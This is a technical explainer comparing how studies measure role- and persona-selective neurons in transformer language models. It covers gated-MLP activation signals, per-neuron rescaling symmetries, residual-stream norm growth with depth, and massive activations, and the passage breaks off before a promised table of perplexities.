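# Comparing neuron selectivity across language models: activation scale, massive activations and relative depth

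## Neurons, roles and how selectivity is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To make each prediction, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, often look for activations that rise or fall with some property of the text. One such property is a role. This can be a word's role in its sentence, such as the agent (the one who does the action), or a role the model is prompted to play, such as a surgeon or an introvert. Researchers call a neuron selective for a role if it behaves differently when the role is present, and several groups have reported such neurons. It is harder to establish whether models from different developers have similar ones, because the models differ in depth and in the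 size of their activations, and the research groups differ in what they measure and even in what they call a neuron.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of $d$ numbers called the residual stream, where $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and can reach tens of thousands for large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Both blocks take the stream as input and add their output back to it.

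Modern models normalise the stream before each block uses it, an arrangement with the name pre-norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the version in the Llama models, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral:

$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is one token's residual stream and $F$ is the attention or MLP block. (There is also a learned gain for each entry, but it can be folded into the next weight matrix.) Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced this operation and showed that its output stays the same when its input is multiplied by a positive constant. A block therefore computes the same thing from $h$ and from $2h$. Normalisation fixes the length of the vector that enters the MLP, but the learned weights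 then rescale that vector by a factor that depends on training, so the neurons of different models are still not on a common scale.

In its plain form the MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $g$ between them. With $x$ for the normalised input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}x) = \sum_j n_j\, v_j, \qquad n_j = g(w_j \cdot x)$$

The sum on the right is the more useful form, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains it. The activation $n_j$ of neuron $j$ increases with the match between the input and a pattern $w_j$, a row of $W_{\text{in}}$. A larger activation adds more of the vector $v_j$, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream. Older models use $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ or $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$ for $g$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal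 distribution. For negative inputs, ReLU gives exactly zero, while GELU gives values slightly below zero.

Most current open models have a gated MLP, which splits the hidden layer into two branches and multiplies them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the whole construction is called SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested it against the plain form at equal size, cutting the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the third matrix's parameters. Held-out log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation, crediting "divine benevolence". According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, SwiGLU has since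 replaced functions like GELU in an architecture that has otherwise changed surprisingly little.

The change matters for studying neurons because a gated neuron has two values that could be called its activation. One is the gate activation, $\mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot x)$. The other is the gate-up product, which is the gate activation times the up branch, $w^{\text{up}}_j \cdot x$. This product is the input to $W_{\text{down}}$. The up branch can be negative. For example, a neuron with a gate activation of 3 and an up branch of −2 is strongly active by its gate, but it adds −6 times its output vector to the residual stream.

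### Neurons and residual coordinates

Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for values that come out of an element-wise nonlinearity, and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". A later survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), also places neurons in the hidden layer of the MLP. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) follows an older, broader usage, in which a neuron is one dimension of the output of any component. By this definition, a layer of BERT base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons and an attention head has 64. Liang, Lai and colleagues also use the broader definition in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025), where "neurons" are entries of the hidden state, or residual coordinates.

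If the residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model still computes the same function, but each residual coordinate now holds a mixture of the old ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes coordinate 212 a more meaningful direction than any other. The hidden layer of the MLP is different because its nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, so a rotation before the nonlinearity changes the result. This gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, but doesn't guarantee it.

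Trained models do not fully match the theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the heavy tails disappeared. They tentatively suspected that the outliers come from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each weight separately. Some residual coordinates are therefore special, but possibly because of how training updates the weights and not because they represent anything. A few take values thousands of times the typical one (massive activations), and these coordinates can rank near the top for any role.

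A residual coordinate is also a running total of what each layer adds. If layer 5 adds something that depends on the persona, the coordinate still differs between personas at layers 6, 7 and 20 unless a later layer cancels it. Counting selective coordinates layer by layer therefore does not show which layers produce the differences. Each layer computes its own neuron activations afresh, and typically has three or four neurons for every residual coordinate.

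### Role conditions

A role condition is a set of inputs or tokens that share a role. Researchers compare it with another set that does not share that role. The role can be semantic. For example, in "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent, the walk is the patient and the park is the location. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) sort examples by roles like these and look for neurons whose activations separate them. The role is a property of the text, and one sentence can contain tokens for several conditions.

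A persona prompt sets the model's role while the task stays the same. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models medical exam questions under ten clinical roles, such as medical student, and under a neutral instruction. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five models how a person of a given age, race or religion would rate a text, and compared this with the same question about no one in particular. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, compared opposite personalities, such as extraverted and introverted, without a neutral condition.

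Which neurons count as selective depends on the comparison. Against a neutral prompt, a neuron that responds to every persona will look selective for each of them. Liang and colleagues found that switching off the units they had picked for one clinical role did about as much damage to the other roles, and concluded that the model has no role-specific pathways. They may be right, but the same result would appear if their comparison had mostly picked units that respond to the presence of any role prompt. Comparing opposed personas with each other cancels the response they share.

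Other properties also vary with the role. English agents usually come before the verb, so a neuron that tracks position can look like an agent neuron. Extraverted and introverted answers contain different words, and a neuron that responds to exclamation marks may separate them very well. Wei and colleagues and Kamruzzaman and colleagues record activations only on the tokens of the answer, which keeps the wording of the persona prompt out of the data but does not control for the wording of the answer.

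### Five decisions

After fixing the conditions, researchers have to decide which signal to record, when a neuron counts as active, how to score selectivity, where to cut off the neuron ranking, and how to put the layers of different models on a common scale.

Even studies of gated models differ in which signal they record. Wei and colleagues record the gate activation. Kamruzzaman and colleagues in effect do the same, because although their formula names the up-projection, they attach their recording code to the activation function, which in Llama-style models receives the gate projection. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of race and ethnicity cues in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, uses the gate-up product. Matrix names also vary, and Wei and colleagues use "gating" matrix for what most others call the up-projection. For role comparisons, the product seems the safer choice.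 A neuron can have the same gate activation under both roles while its up branch changes sign. It then pushes the residual stream in opposite directions under the two roles, but a recording of the gate activation shows no difference. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) argues more generally that one cannot tell what a gated neuron does from its input and output weights without considering the gating.

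Deciding whether a neuron is active requires a cutoff. Zero is the natural choice for ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero. It suits gated neurons less well, because their activation is a product that can be large and negative. In any model, a cutoff of zero also treats activations of 0.01 and 50 the same. Kamruzzaman and colleagues instead call a neuron active if its activation is among the ten largest in its layer on at least one token of the answer. Some studies use the activation values directly, without a cutoff.

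| Study | Signal | Active when | Selectivity score | Selection cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Residual coordinates, averaged over tokens | No threshold | Absolute difference between the two averages | Top 4 layers, then for example the top 5% in each |
| Wei and colleagues | Gate activation | Above zero | Difference in the share of tokens on which it is active | 10 percentage points |
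| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Gate activation | Among the top 10 in its layer | In the active set with the persona, not in the set without it | None beyond the top 10 |
| Griffiths and Musolesi | MLP activations | No threshold | Weight in a principal component that separates the roles | Top 5 per component, up to 20 per layer |

(A principal component is a direction along which the activations vary a lot together. Griffiths and Musolesi keep the components on which the roles differ significantly and take the neurons that contribute most to them.)

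Whether a count of selective neurons is informative depends on the selection cut-off. With a fixed score, like the 10 points of Wei and colleagues, one model may have many selective neurons and another hardly any. With a fixed share, the rule determines the count. A rule that takes the top 5% selects that share even in a model on which the role has almost no effect, so finding "as many" selective neurons in two model families under such a rule is not evidence that they are similarly selective. A high count also need not mean a large effect on behaviour. In the comparison by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, personas brought in the most new neurons in the DeepSeek model, but demographic prompts did the least to move that model's ratings towards those of human annotators.

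Layer numbers are not comparable across models of different depths. Wei and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and report a particularly wide spread between conversation topics at layer 16. That layer is halfway through Llama's 32 layers but only 44% of the way through Qwen's 36. The problem is worse in shallow models. Griffiths and Musolesi find that neurons selective for agent, location and manner concentrate in layers 0 and 1, which they describe as early. Those are the only layers in their smallest model and the first quarter of the layers in their largest. The usual remedy is to compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer's position divided by the number of layers.

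### Two neurons in two models

An invented example shows how much can depend on the score alone. Neuron A belongs to one model and neuron B to another. The signal is the gate-up product, and its values are normally distributed within each condition.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean under the role | 50 | 0.9 |
| Mean without the role | 40 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation in each condition | 20 | 0.2 |
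| Raw difference | 10 | 0.6 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.5 | 3 |

A's raw difference is almost 17 times B's, but B's difference is six times A's when measured in standard deviations. The second ranking fits better with what most people mean by selective. Someone guessing from a single activation whether the role was present, with both cases equally likely, would be right about 60% of the time with A and 93% with B.

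A's larger raw difference also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying B's up-projection weights by 100 and dividing its output vector by 100 would raise B's raw difference to 60, six times A's, without changing what the second model computes. B's difference in standard deviations would still be 3. A study that compared the share of tokens on which each neuron is above zero, and required a difference of 10 percentage points, would reject both neurons, because A goes from 98% without the role to 99% with it, and B from 93% to almost 100%.

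Real models can differ in activation scale more than these two do. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 open checkpoints. The largest activation was in the hundreds for Qwen3.5 models and around 700,000 for Gemma3-27B-it. This maximum was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 checkpoints in their main analysis, so the warning applies most directly to studies that rank residual coordinates by raw difference.

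Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback too, because it discards the size of the neuron's contribution. B would still score 3 even if its output vector were so short that it had almost no effect on the rest of the model.

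## Why activation magnitudes differ between layers and models

Like neuron B, any neuron in a gated MLP can have its activations scaled up a hundredfold without changing what the model computes. Some differences in activation size between models may therefore reflect only a difference in scaling. Others come from the architecture, because the norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, and others from training.

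### One free factor per neuron

In a gated MLP, neuron $j$ adds a vector to the residual stream, namely its gate-up product times its output vector $v_j$. Multiply its row of the up matrix by a number $c$, and divide $v_j$, its column of the down matrix, by the same $c$:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot x)\,(c\,w^{\text{up}}_j \cdot x)\,\frac{v_j}{c} \;=\; \mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{up}}_j \cdot x)\,v_j$$

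The two factors cancel, so the residual stream, all later layers and the predictions don't change. But the measured gate-up product is now $c$ times its old value.

Each neuron can have its own factor, so someone could freely set about 459,000 factors in Llama 3.1 8B, one per neuron, without changing any prediction. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes the rescaling with any invertible diagonal matrix, so the factors can also be negative. With $c = -1$, a neuron's product that was positive on 30% of tokens becomes positive on the other 70%.

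The scaling factor multiplies a neuron's raw difference between role conditions, so a suitable choice of factors can rank the neurons in any order, as long as none of the differences is exactly zero. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves a similar result for importance scores based on gradients. Kim's experiments mostly concern attention heads, where scaling up the query matrix can similarly be offset by scaling down the key matrix. In the most extreme case, Kim rescaled a sentiment classifier without changing its predictions, then used gradient scores to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. The two choices differed in four heads, and one pruned model was right 94.84% of the time while the other was right 50.92% of the time, which is roughly chance.

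Kim rescaled that model on purpose, so we can't infer from the result how far ordinary training pushes these factors. The same paper's eight public checkpoints suggest that it may not be very far, since factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired matrices. Those factors apply to whole projections, though, and single neurons may vary more. Compression software can also rescale a model. Kim notes that some quantisation methods even out the weights of adjacent layers, or move scale from activations into a weight matrix, before they reduce numerical precision. A compressed copy can therefore have different activations from the original for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

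### Why the gate activation is better anchored

A plain ReLU MLP can be rescaled in the same way, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying a neuron's input row by $c$ and dividing its output column by $c$ multiplies the activation by $c$ and leaves the MLP's output unchanged. The factor has to be positive here, so rescaling can't change whether the activation is above zero.

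The outputs of SiLU and GELU do not scale in proportion to their inputs. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises SiLU's output from 0.73 to 1.76, rather than to 1.46, and GELU's from 0.84 to 1.95, rather than to 1.68. For this reason, *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) leaves GELU layers out of a method that rescales pairs of matrices during training, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) excludes the gate matrix of SwiGLU from its list of symmetries.

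| Recorded signal | Exact rescaling | Effect on the recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in a plain ReLU MLP | Any positive $c$ | Multiplied by $c$ |
| Activation in a plain GELU MLP | None | Fixed |
| Gate activation in a gated MLP with SiLU or GELU | None | Fixed |
| Gate-up product in a gated MLP | Any nonzero $c$ | Multiplied by $c$; the sign can flip |

Of the two signals in a gated MLP, the gate activation has the less arbitrary scale. It also has a minimum of about −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU, whatever the weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* notes that Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, while Gemma uses GeGLU, which has GELU in the gate instead of SiLU. A gate activation of −0.25 is therefore possible in Llama but not in Gemma.

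SiLU constrains the activation scale of some neurons less than others. Far from zero, it is almost the same as ReLU (at an input of 10 it gives 9.9995). If a neuron's gate inputs are nearly always that large, whether positive or negative, rescaling its gate row and compensating in its output column would hardly affect the model.

### Activation times output norm

This leaves an awkward choice between the gate-up product, whose scale is arbitrary, and the gate activation, which misses changes of sign in the up branch. One way out is to keep the product and multiply its size by the length of the neuron's output vector:

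$$|n_j|\,\lVert v_j \rVert = |c\,n_j|\,\left\lVert \frac{v_j}{c} \right\rVert$$

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector gives the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. This product stays the same when the neuron's up row is multiplied by a constant and its output vector is divided by the same constant. Suppose that neuron A from the earlier example has an output vector of length 0.05 and neuron B has one of length 1. A's raw difference of 10 becomes 0.5, and B's raw difference of 0.6 stays 0.6. Rescaling B's up row by 100 in this way gives a raw difference of 60 and an output vector of length 0.01, so the product is still 0.6.

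Several papers already use this quantity, usually for other purposes. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) ranks neurons by it, because activation alone measures only how strongly a neuron responds and output norm alone measures only how much effect it could have if it did. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) uses it to decide whether a neuron is active at all. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) divides it by the sum over all neurons in the layer to get each neuron's share. In the two older models of that study, the ten neurons with the largest shares on a token were 0.24% of the layer's neurons and typically made up around 5% of the total.

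*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) instead divides by the length of the MLP's whole output. With this formula, a neuron's value can exceed 1, because output vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in the MLP's output but not in the sum of their lengths.

All of these formulas discard the sign, which matters for role comparisons. A neuron with a product of 2 under the role and −2 without it has the same absolute value in both conditions. The difference between the conditions should therefore come first and the length second:

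$$\big|\,\bar n_j^{\,\text{role}} - \bar n_j^{\,\text{no role}}\,\big|\;\lVert v_j \rVert$$

Even then, A and B belong to different models, and B's value of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual stream vector that B adds to.

### The residual stream grows with depth

In a pre-norm model, each block adds its output to the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that at the start of training, every block's output has the same expected length because every block works on a normalised input. The sum gets longer as more blocks add to it. Its length would grow roughly with the square root of the number of blocks if the outputs were all at right angles to each other, and in proportion to the number of blocks if they all pointed the same way.

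Because the stream is longer at later blocks, adding a vector of the same length changes its direction less. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) says this pressures deep layers to produce larger outputs to keep their influence. Training can enlarge these layers' weights, but most developers also use weight decay, which counteracts this by penalizing large weights.

Measurements confirm the growth, though its rate varies. The 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* found that the norm in GPT2-XL rises by about 4.5% per layer, which would multiply it by roughly eight over 48 layers. Its favoured explanation is that normalisation makes existing content in the stream hard to cancel but easy to outweigh by adding something slightly larger. Across the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base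 and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output before adding it, which may partly explain its smaller growth. The per-layer growth factor for the Qwen model was 1.326, which can't apply to all 36 layers because it would multiply the norm by more than 25,000.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream grows quickly with depth, while the block outputs grow more slowly. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. They measured this on ten maths problems, so the exact shape may depend on the text, but they report the main results for other Llama and Qwen models too. For selectivity, this means that a neuron in layer 60 probably matters less than one in layer 10 with the same output length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth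 with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same point geometrically, showing that an update that would turn a short stream substantially barely turns a long one.

The norm of the residual stream has little to do with how well a model works. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) replaced the separate normalisation gains of each layer with one shared gain that varies with depth by a formula, and also applied this gain to the blocks' outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream ended with four times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model, or about twice the norm, and the model had a lower loss. In a looped model, which runs some of its layers repeatedly, the method raised the norm of the internal state from $10^3$ to about $10^9$, while validation perplexity fell only from 12.49 to 12.09.

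Absolute lengths also aren't comparable between models, because a pre-norm model's residual stream can be rescaled with almost no effect on its predictions. If the token embeddings and everything the blocks write to the stream are multiplied by 10, every residual coordinate becomes ten times larger. Each block normalises its input, so it computes the same thing as before, and the final normalisation removes the factor before the model makes its prediction. (The small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero makes a negligible difference.) Activation times output norm also grows tenfold. Dividing it by the norm of the stream at that layer removes this factor and shows how large the neuron's contribution is relative to what was already in the stream.

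Some of the newest models no longer build the residual stream by plain addition. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Kimi's developers replaced the sum with Attention Residuals, which combine earlier outputs using weights the model computes. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 does this by grouping its 93 layers into eight blocks and choosing among at most nine sources at a time. A residual coordinate in such a model is not a running total, so one should measure whether its magnitude grows with depth rather than assume it does.

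### What RMSNorm shields and what it doesn't

Because of RMSNorm, a stream that is 4.4 times longer but points the same way produces exactly the same neuron activations. Residual coordinates have no such protection. Each of them would be 4.4 times larger. (The stream's length matters more in training, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, and Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) explain why in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*: a longer stream weakens the gradients that pass back through the normalisation.)

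Raw activation differences grow with the residual stream. Suppose that a persona prompt shifts some residual coordinate by 2% of the stream's length in every layer. If that length grows by a factor of 4.4 from the first layer to the last, so does the raw shift, and a ranking across layers favours late coordinates. A rule like that of Liang and colleagues, which scores residual coordinates by absolute difference and keeps the top four layers, can favour deep layers for this reason alone. Massive activations make the problem worse for a few coordinates.

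The scale of neuron activations can also vary with depth because of RMSNorm's learned gains. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains before the MLP grow with depth across 16 models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the average gain rises almost steadily from layer to layer, and about 99% of the entries follow the same trajectory. Larger gains produce larger inputs to the neurons, unless the weights in the gate and up matrices shrink to compensate. They measured the gains and not the neuron activations, so how much this growth affects the neurons is an open question. It is still reason enough not to assume that neurons in layers 3 and 30 have a common scale.

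### Measured differences between families

Gate activations don't seem to be comparable across models, even though rescaling can't change them. The best evidence comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a study of neurons that respond to particular languages. For each language, the study took the neurons picked by an existing method, LAPE, and averaged their gate activations on text in that language.

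| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3 ÷ Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.16 | 2.6 |
| Japanese | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.93 | 3.7 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.47 | 2.88 | 4.4 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.52 | 2.88 | 4.6 |
| Indonesian | 0.55 | 0.29 | 3.18 | 5.8 |
| Vietnamese | 0.52 | 0.43 | 3.12 | 6.0 |

The Llama averages run from about 0.4 to 0.7 and the Qwen averages from 1.0 to 3.2, so an activation threshold of 0.8 would be above every Llama average and below every Qwen one. The ratio between the two models, shown in the last column, ranges from 2.3 for English to 6.0 for Vietnamese, so no single conversion factor would put the two models' averages on the same scale.

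These averages don't establish that Qwen models have larger gate activations in general, because they cover only three models of different sizes, and the neurons were selected with LAPE separately in each model and may sit in different layers. The comparison is still relevant, because researchers who compare selective neurons across families also have a different set of neurons in each model and can't assume that their values mean the same thing. Most of the gap seems to come from scale. For the neurons selected for French with the study's own method, the average activations were 1.13 in Llama and 3.28 in Qwen, but 2.03 and 2.05 in units of each neuron's standard deviation.

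Even within one model, the scale depends on which signal is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spread between a neuron's average values in different languages had a median of 0.077 for the gate activation and 0.018 for the gate-up product. Cancellation probably explains some of this gap, because the product is positive about half the time, so its positive and negative values pull the average towards zero. A cut-off of 0.05 on the difference between conditions might be reasonable for the gate activation but would reject most neurons if applied to the product. The 0.018 also depends on the free factors, so it has no meaning as an absolute number.

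Residual coordinates vary far more than this between models, as the maxima for Qwen3.5 and Gemma3-27B-it showed. Models in the same family also can't be assumed to have similar activation scales. Growth is slow in Gemma-2-2B, while the maximum in Gemma3-27B-it is huge, so two Gemma models can be at opposite ends of the range, depending on the model and the statistic.

### What happens when layers are pooled

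If layers differ in scale, a single ranking over all of them may mostly sort neurons by layer. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) ran a small test that shows how such a ranking can go wrong. They trained ten tiny classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of five neurons in the part they examined. They switched off one neuron at a time, recorded the drop in accuracy, and checked how well various importance measures predicted the ranking of the drops, using a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (perfect).

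| Importance measure | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of outgoing weights | +0.12 | +0.57 | +0.28 | −0.40 |
| Taylor saliency | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Mean size of activation | +0.24 | −0.20 | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Standard deviation of activation | +0.40 | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.13 |
| Vulnerability | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 | +0.72 |

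Within each layer, neurons with larger outgoing weights tended to matter more, though only slightly in the first layer. When neurons from all layers were pooled, those with larger weights appeared to matter less. This reversal can happen because neurons generally mattered less in layers with larger weights, and the differences between layers were much larger than those within them. Gutknecht and colleagues propose a measure called vulnerability, which is the share of the total information about the digit that is lost when a neuron is removed. It has no units and remains reliable when layers are pooled.

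Taylor saliency is the more worrying case because its correlation changed sign even though rescaling does not affect the score. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and a rescaling cancels out in products of this kind, as Kim points out in the paper on gradients. A score can therefore be unaffected by the free factors and still not be comparable between layers, and activation times output norm could fail in the same way.

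These were toy networks with saturated tanh neurons and no residual stream, and several of the correlations within layers are too weak to distinguish from chance, so −0.40 is not a reliable estimate for a language model. But the mechanism only requires layers that differ in scale, which language models have. The obvious precaution is to rank neurons within each layer. However, taking the same share from every layer fixes in advance how many selective neurons each layer has, so the ranking can no longer show where in the model they concentrate.

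## Massive activations: definitions, location and formation

Ranking within each layer removes differences in scale between layers, but it does not help with extreme values inside a single layer. Most language models have a few such values in their residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the median residual coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.2, while the largest reaches about 2,600 on one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Massive activations hardly change from text to text, so they carry little information about a role, however high they rank.

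### Absolute and relative definitions

Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value (one residual coordinate on one token) as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. On a short sentence, Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 values per layer, and at most four of them are massive.

The first condition depends on the scale of the residual stream, which is partly arbitrary. Dividing Llama 2 7B's stream by 100 would reduce its largest value to 26, which would fail the condition even though it would still be 13,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that small models show the same pattern at lower values, so a threshold of 100 can miss it. The paper instead uses the layer where the ratio of the largest value to the median is highest, and takes the largest coordinate there.

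Ratios can also mislead because the median, their denominator, can change during training. If the median falls faster than the massive activation, the ratio rises even though the massive activation is shrinking.

An older rule comes from LLM.int8(), a method for running models in 8-bit arithmetic. It classifies a whole coordinate as an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied this rule to Llama 2 7B and 13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which had massive activations. This is probably because of the token condition, which requires a coordinate to be large on about 246 tokens in a text of 4,096, whereas Llama 2 7B has massive activations on only one or two. An analysis that excludes outlier dimensions can therefore still include every massive activation.

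The fixed value of 6 also transfers badly between models. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and gradient clipping, and in two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16. A threshold of 6 was too high to flag any coordinate in any variant. They tried several adaptations of the rule, but none gave results clearly related to how much 8-bit conversion degraded a model. Variants with no outliers under the threshold of 6 could still differ in how much error conversion caused. In the layer they show as an example, the error in the attention inputs was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model.

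A threshold in standard deviations adapts to each model's scale, but it can still be too strict for some models. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched six models of the BERT family for coordinates of each layer's final normalisation whose learned gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers. This worked for four models, but they had to lower the layer requirement to a third for BERT-large and the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa.

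Zeroing the 48 parameters of RoBERTa's outliers raised the model's loss from 1.99 to 7.85, the largest increase among the six models. Zeroing 48 parameters of randomly chosen coordinates raised it only to 2.00. The original rule would apparently have missed these outliers.

| Rule | What it flags | Criterion | Affected by the overall scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | One coordinate on one token | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | First condition only |
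| *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* | One coordinate on the spike token | Largest value in the layer with the highest ratio to the median | No |
| LLM.int8() | A coordinate | Above 6 on 6% of tokens and in 25% of layers | Yes |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | A coordinate, from normalisation weights | 3 standard deviations from the mean in half of the layers | No |

A relative criterion is better than an absolute one for comparing model families, but no single ratio will suit every model, so it helps to look at the sorted magnitudes first. In Llama 2 13B the four largest are 1,264, 781, 51 and 50.5, so any cut-off between 51 and 781 selects the same two values. Mixtral 8x7B has no such gap after its second value. Its third to fifth values are 1,015, 468 and 303, and its tenth is still 183, so at least ten values exceed 100 but only about five reach 1,000 times the median.

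*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* measures this gap as the largest ratio between neighbouring values in the sorted list for the spike token. In Pythia-410m, this ratio grew from about 1 to about 17 over training. In the paper's own small models, which had much less training, the magnitudes formed a continuum, so any count of massive activations would depend entirely on the threshold.

### Which coordinates, tokens and layers

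Within one model, massive activations occur in the same few coordinates whatever the input. These are coordinates 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, and 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B. The numbers have no meaning outside their own model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no two of them shared any of their top three coordinates.

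The first token of a text is nearly always a spike token, whatever the word means. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them became spike tokens. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values.

Models differ in which tokens besides the first carry massive activations. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token does. Llama 2 7B also has them on the first full stop or line break. Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B also have them on other punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". A persona prompt that adds a line break can therefore create massive activations in one model but not in another.

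Massive activations appear after an early layer, keep nearly the same value through the middle of the model and disappear near the end. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they last from layer 2 to layer 30. Over 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean.

Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that the model uses these values as a constant bias. When they set Llama 2 7B's massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. The model's performance therefore depends on the values being present, but doesn't seem to depend on how they vary between texts. Any difference between role conditions could come only from that variation.

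### Models that break the pattern

Later work found many exceptions to this dependence. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing test on a much wider range of models, with a start-of-text marker at the beginning of each input. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

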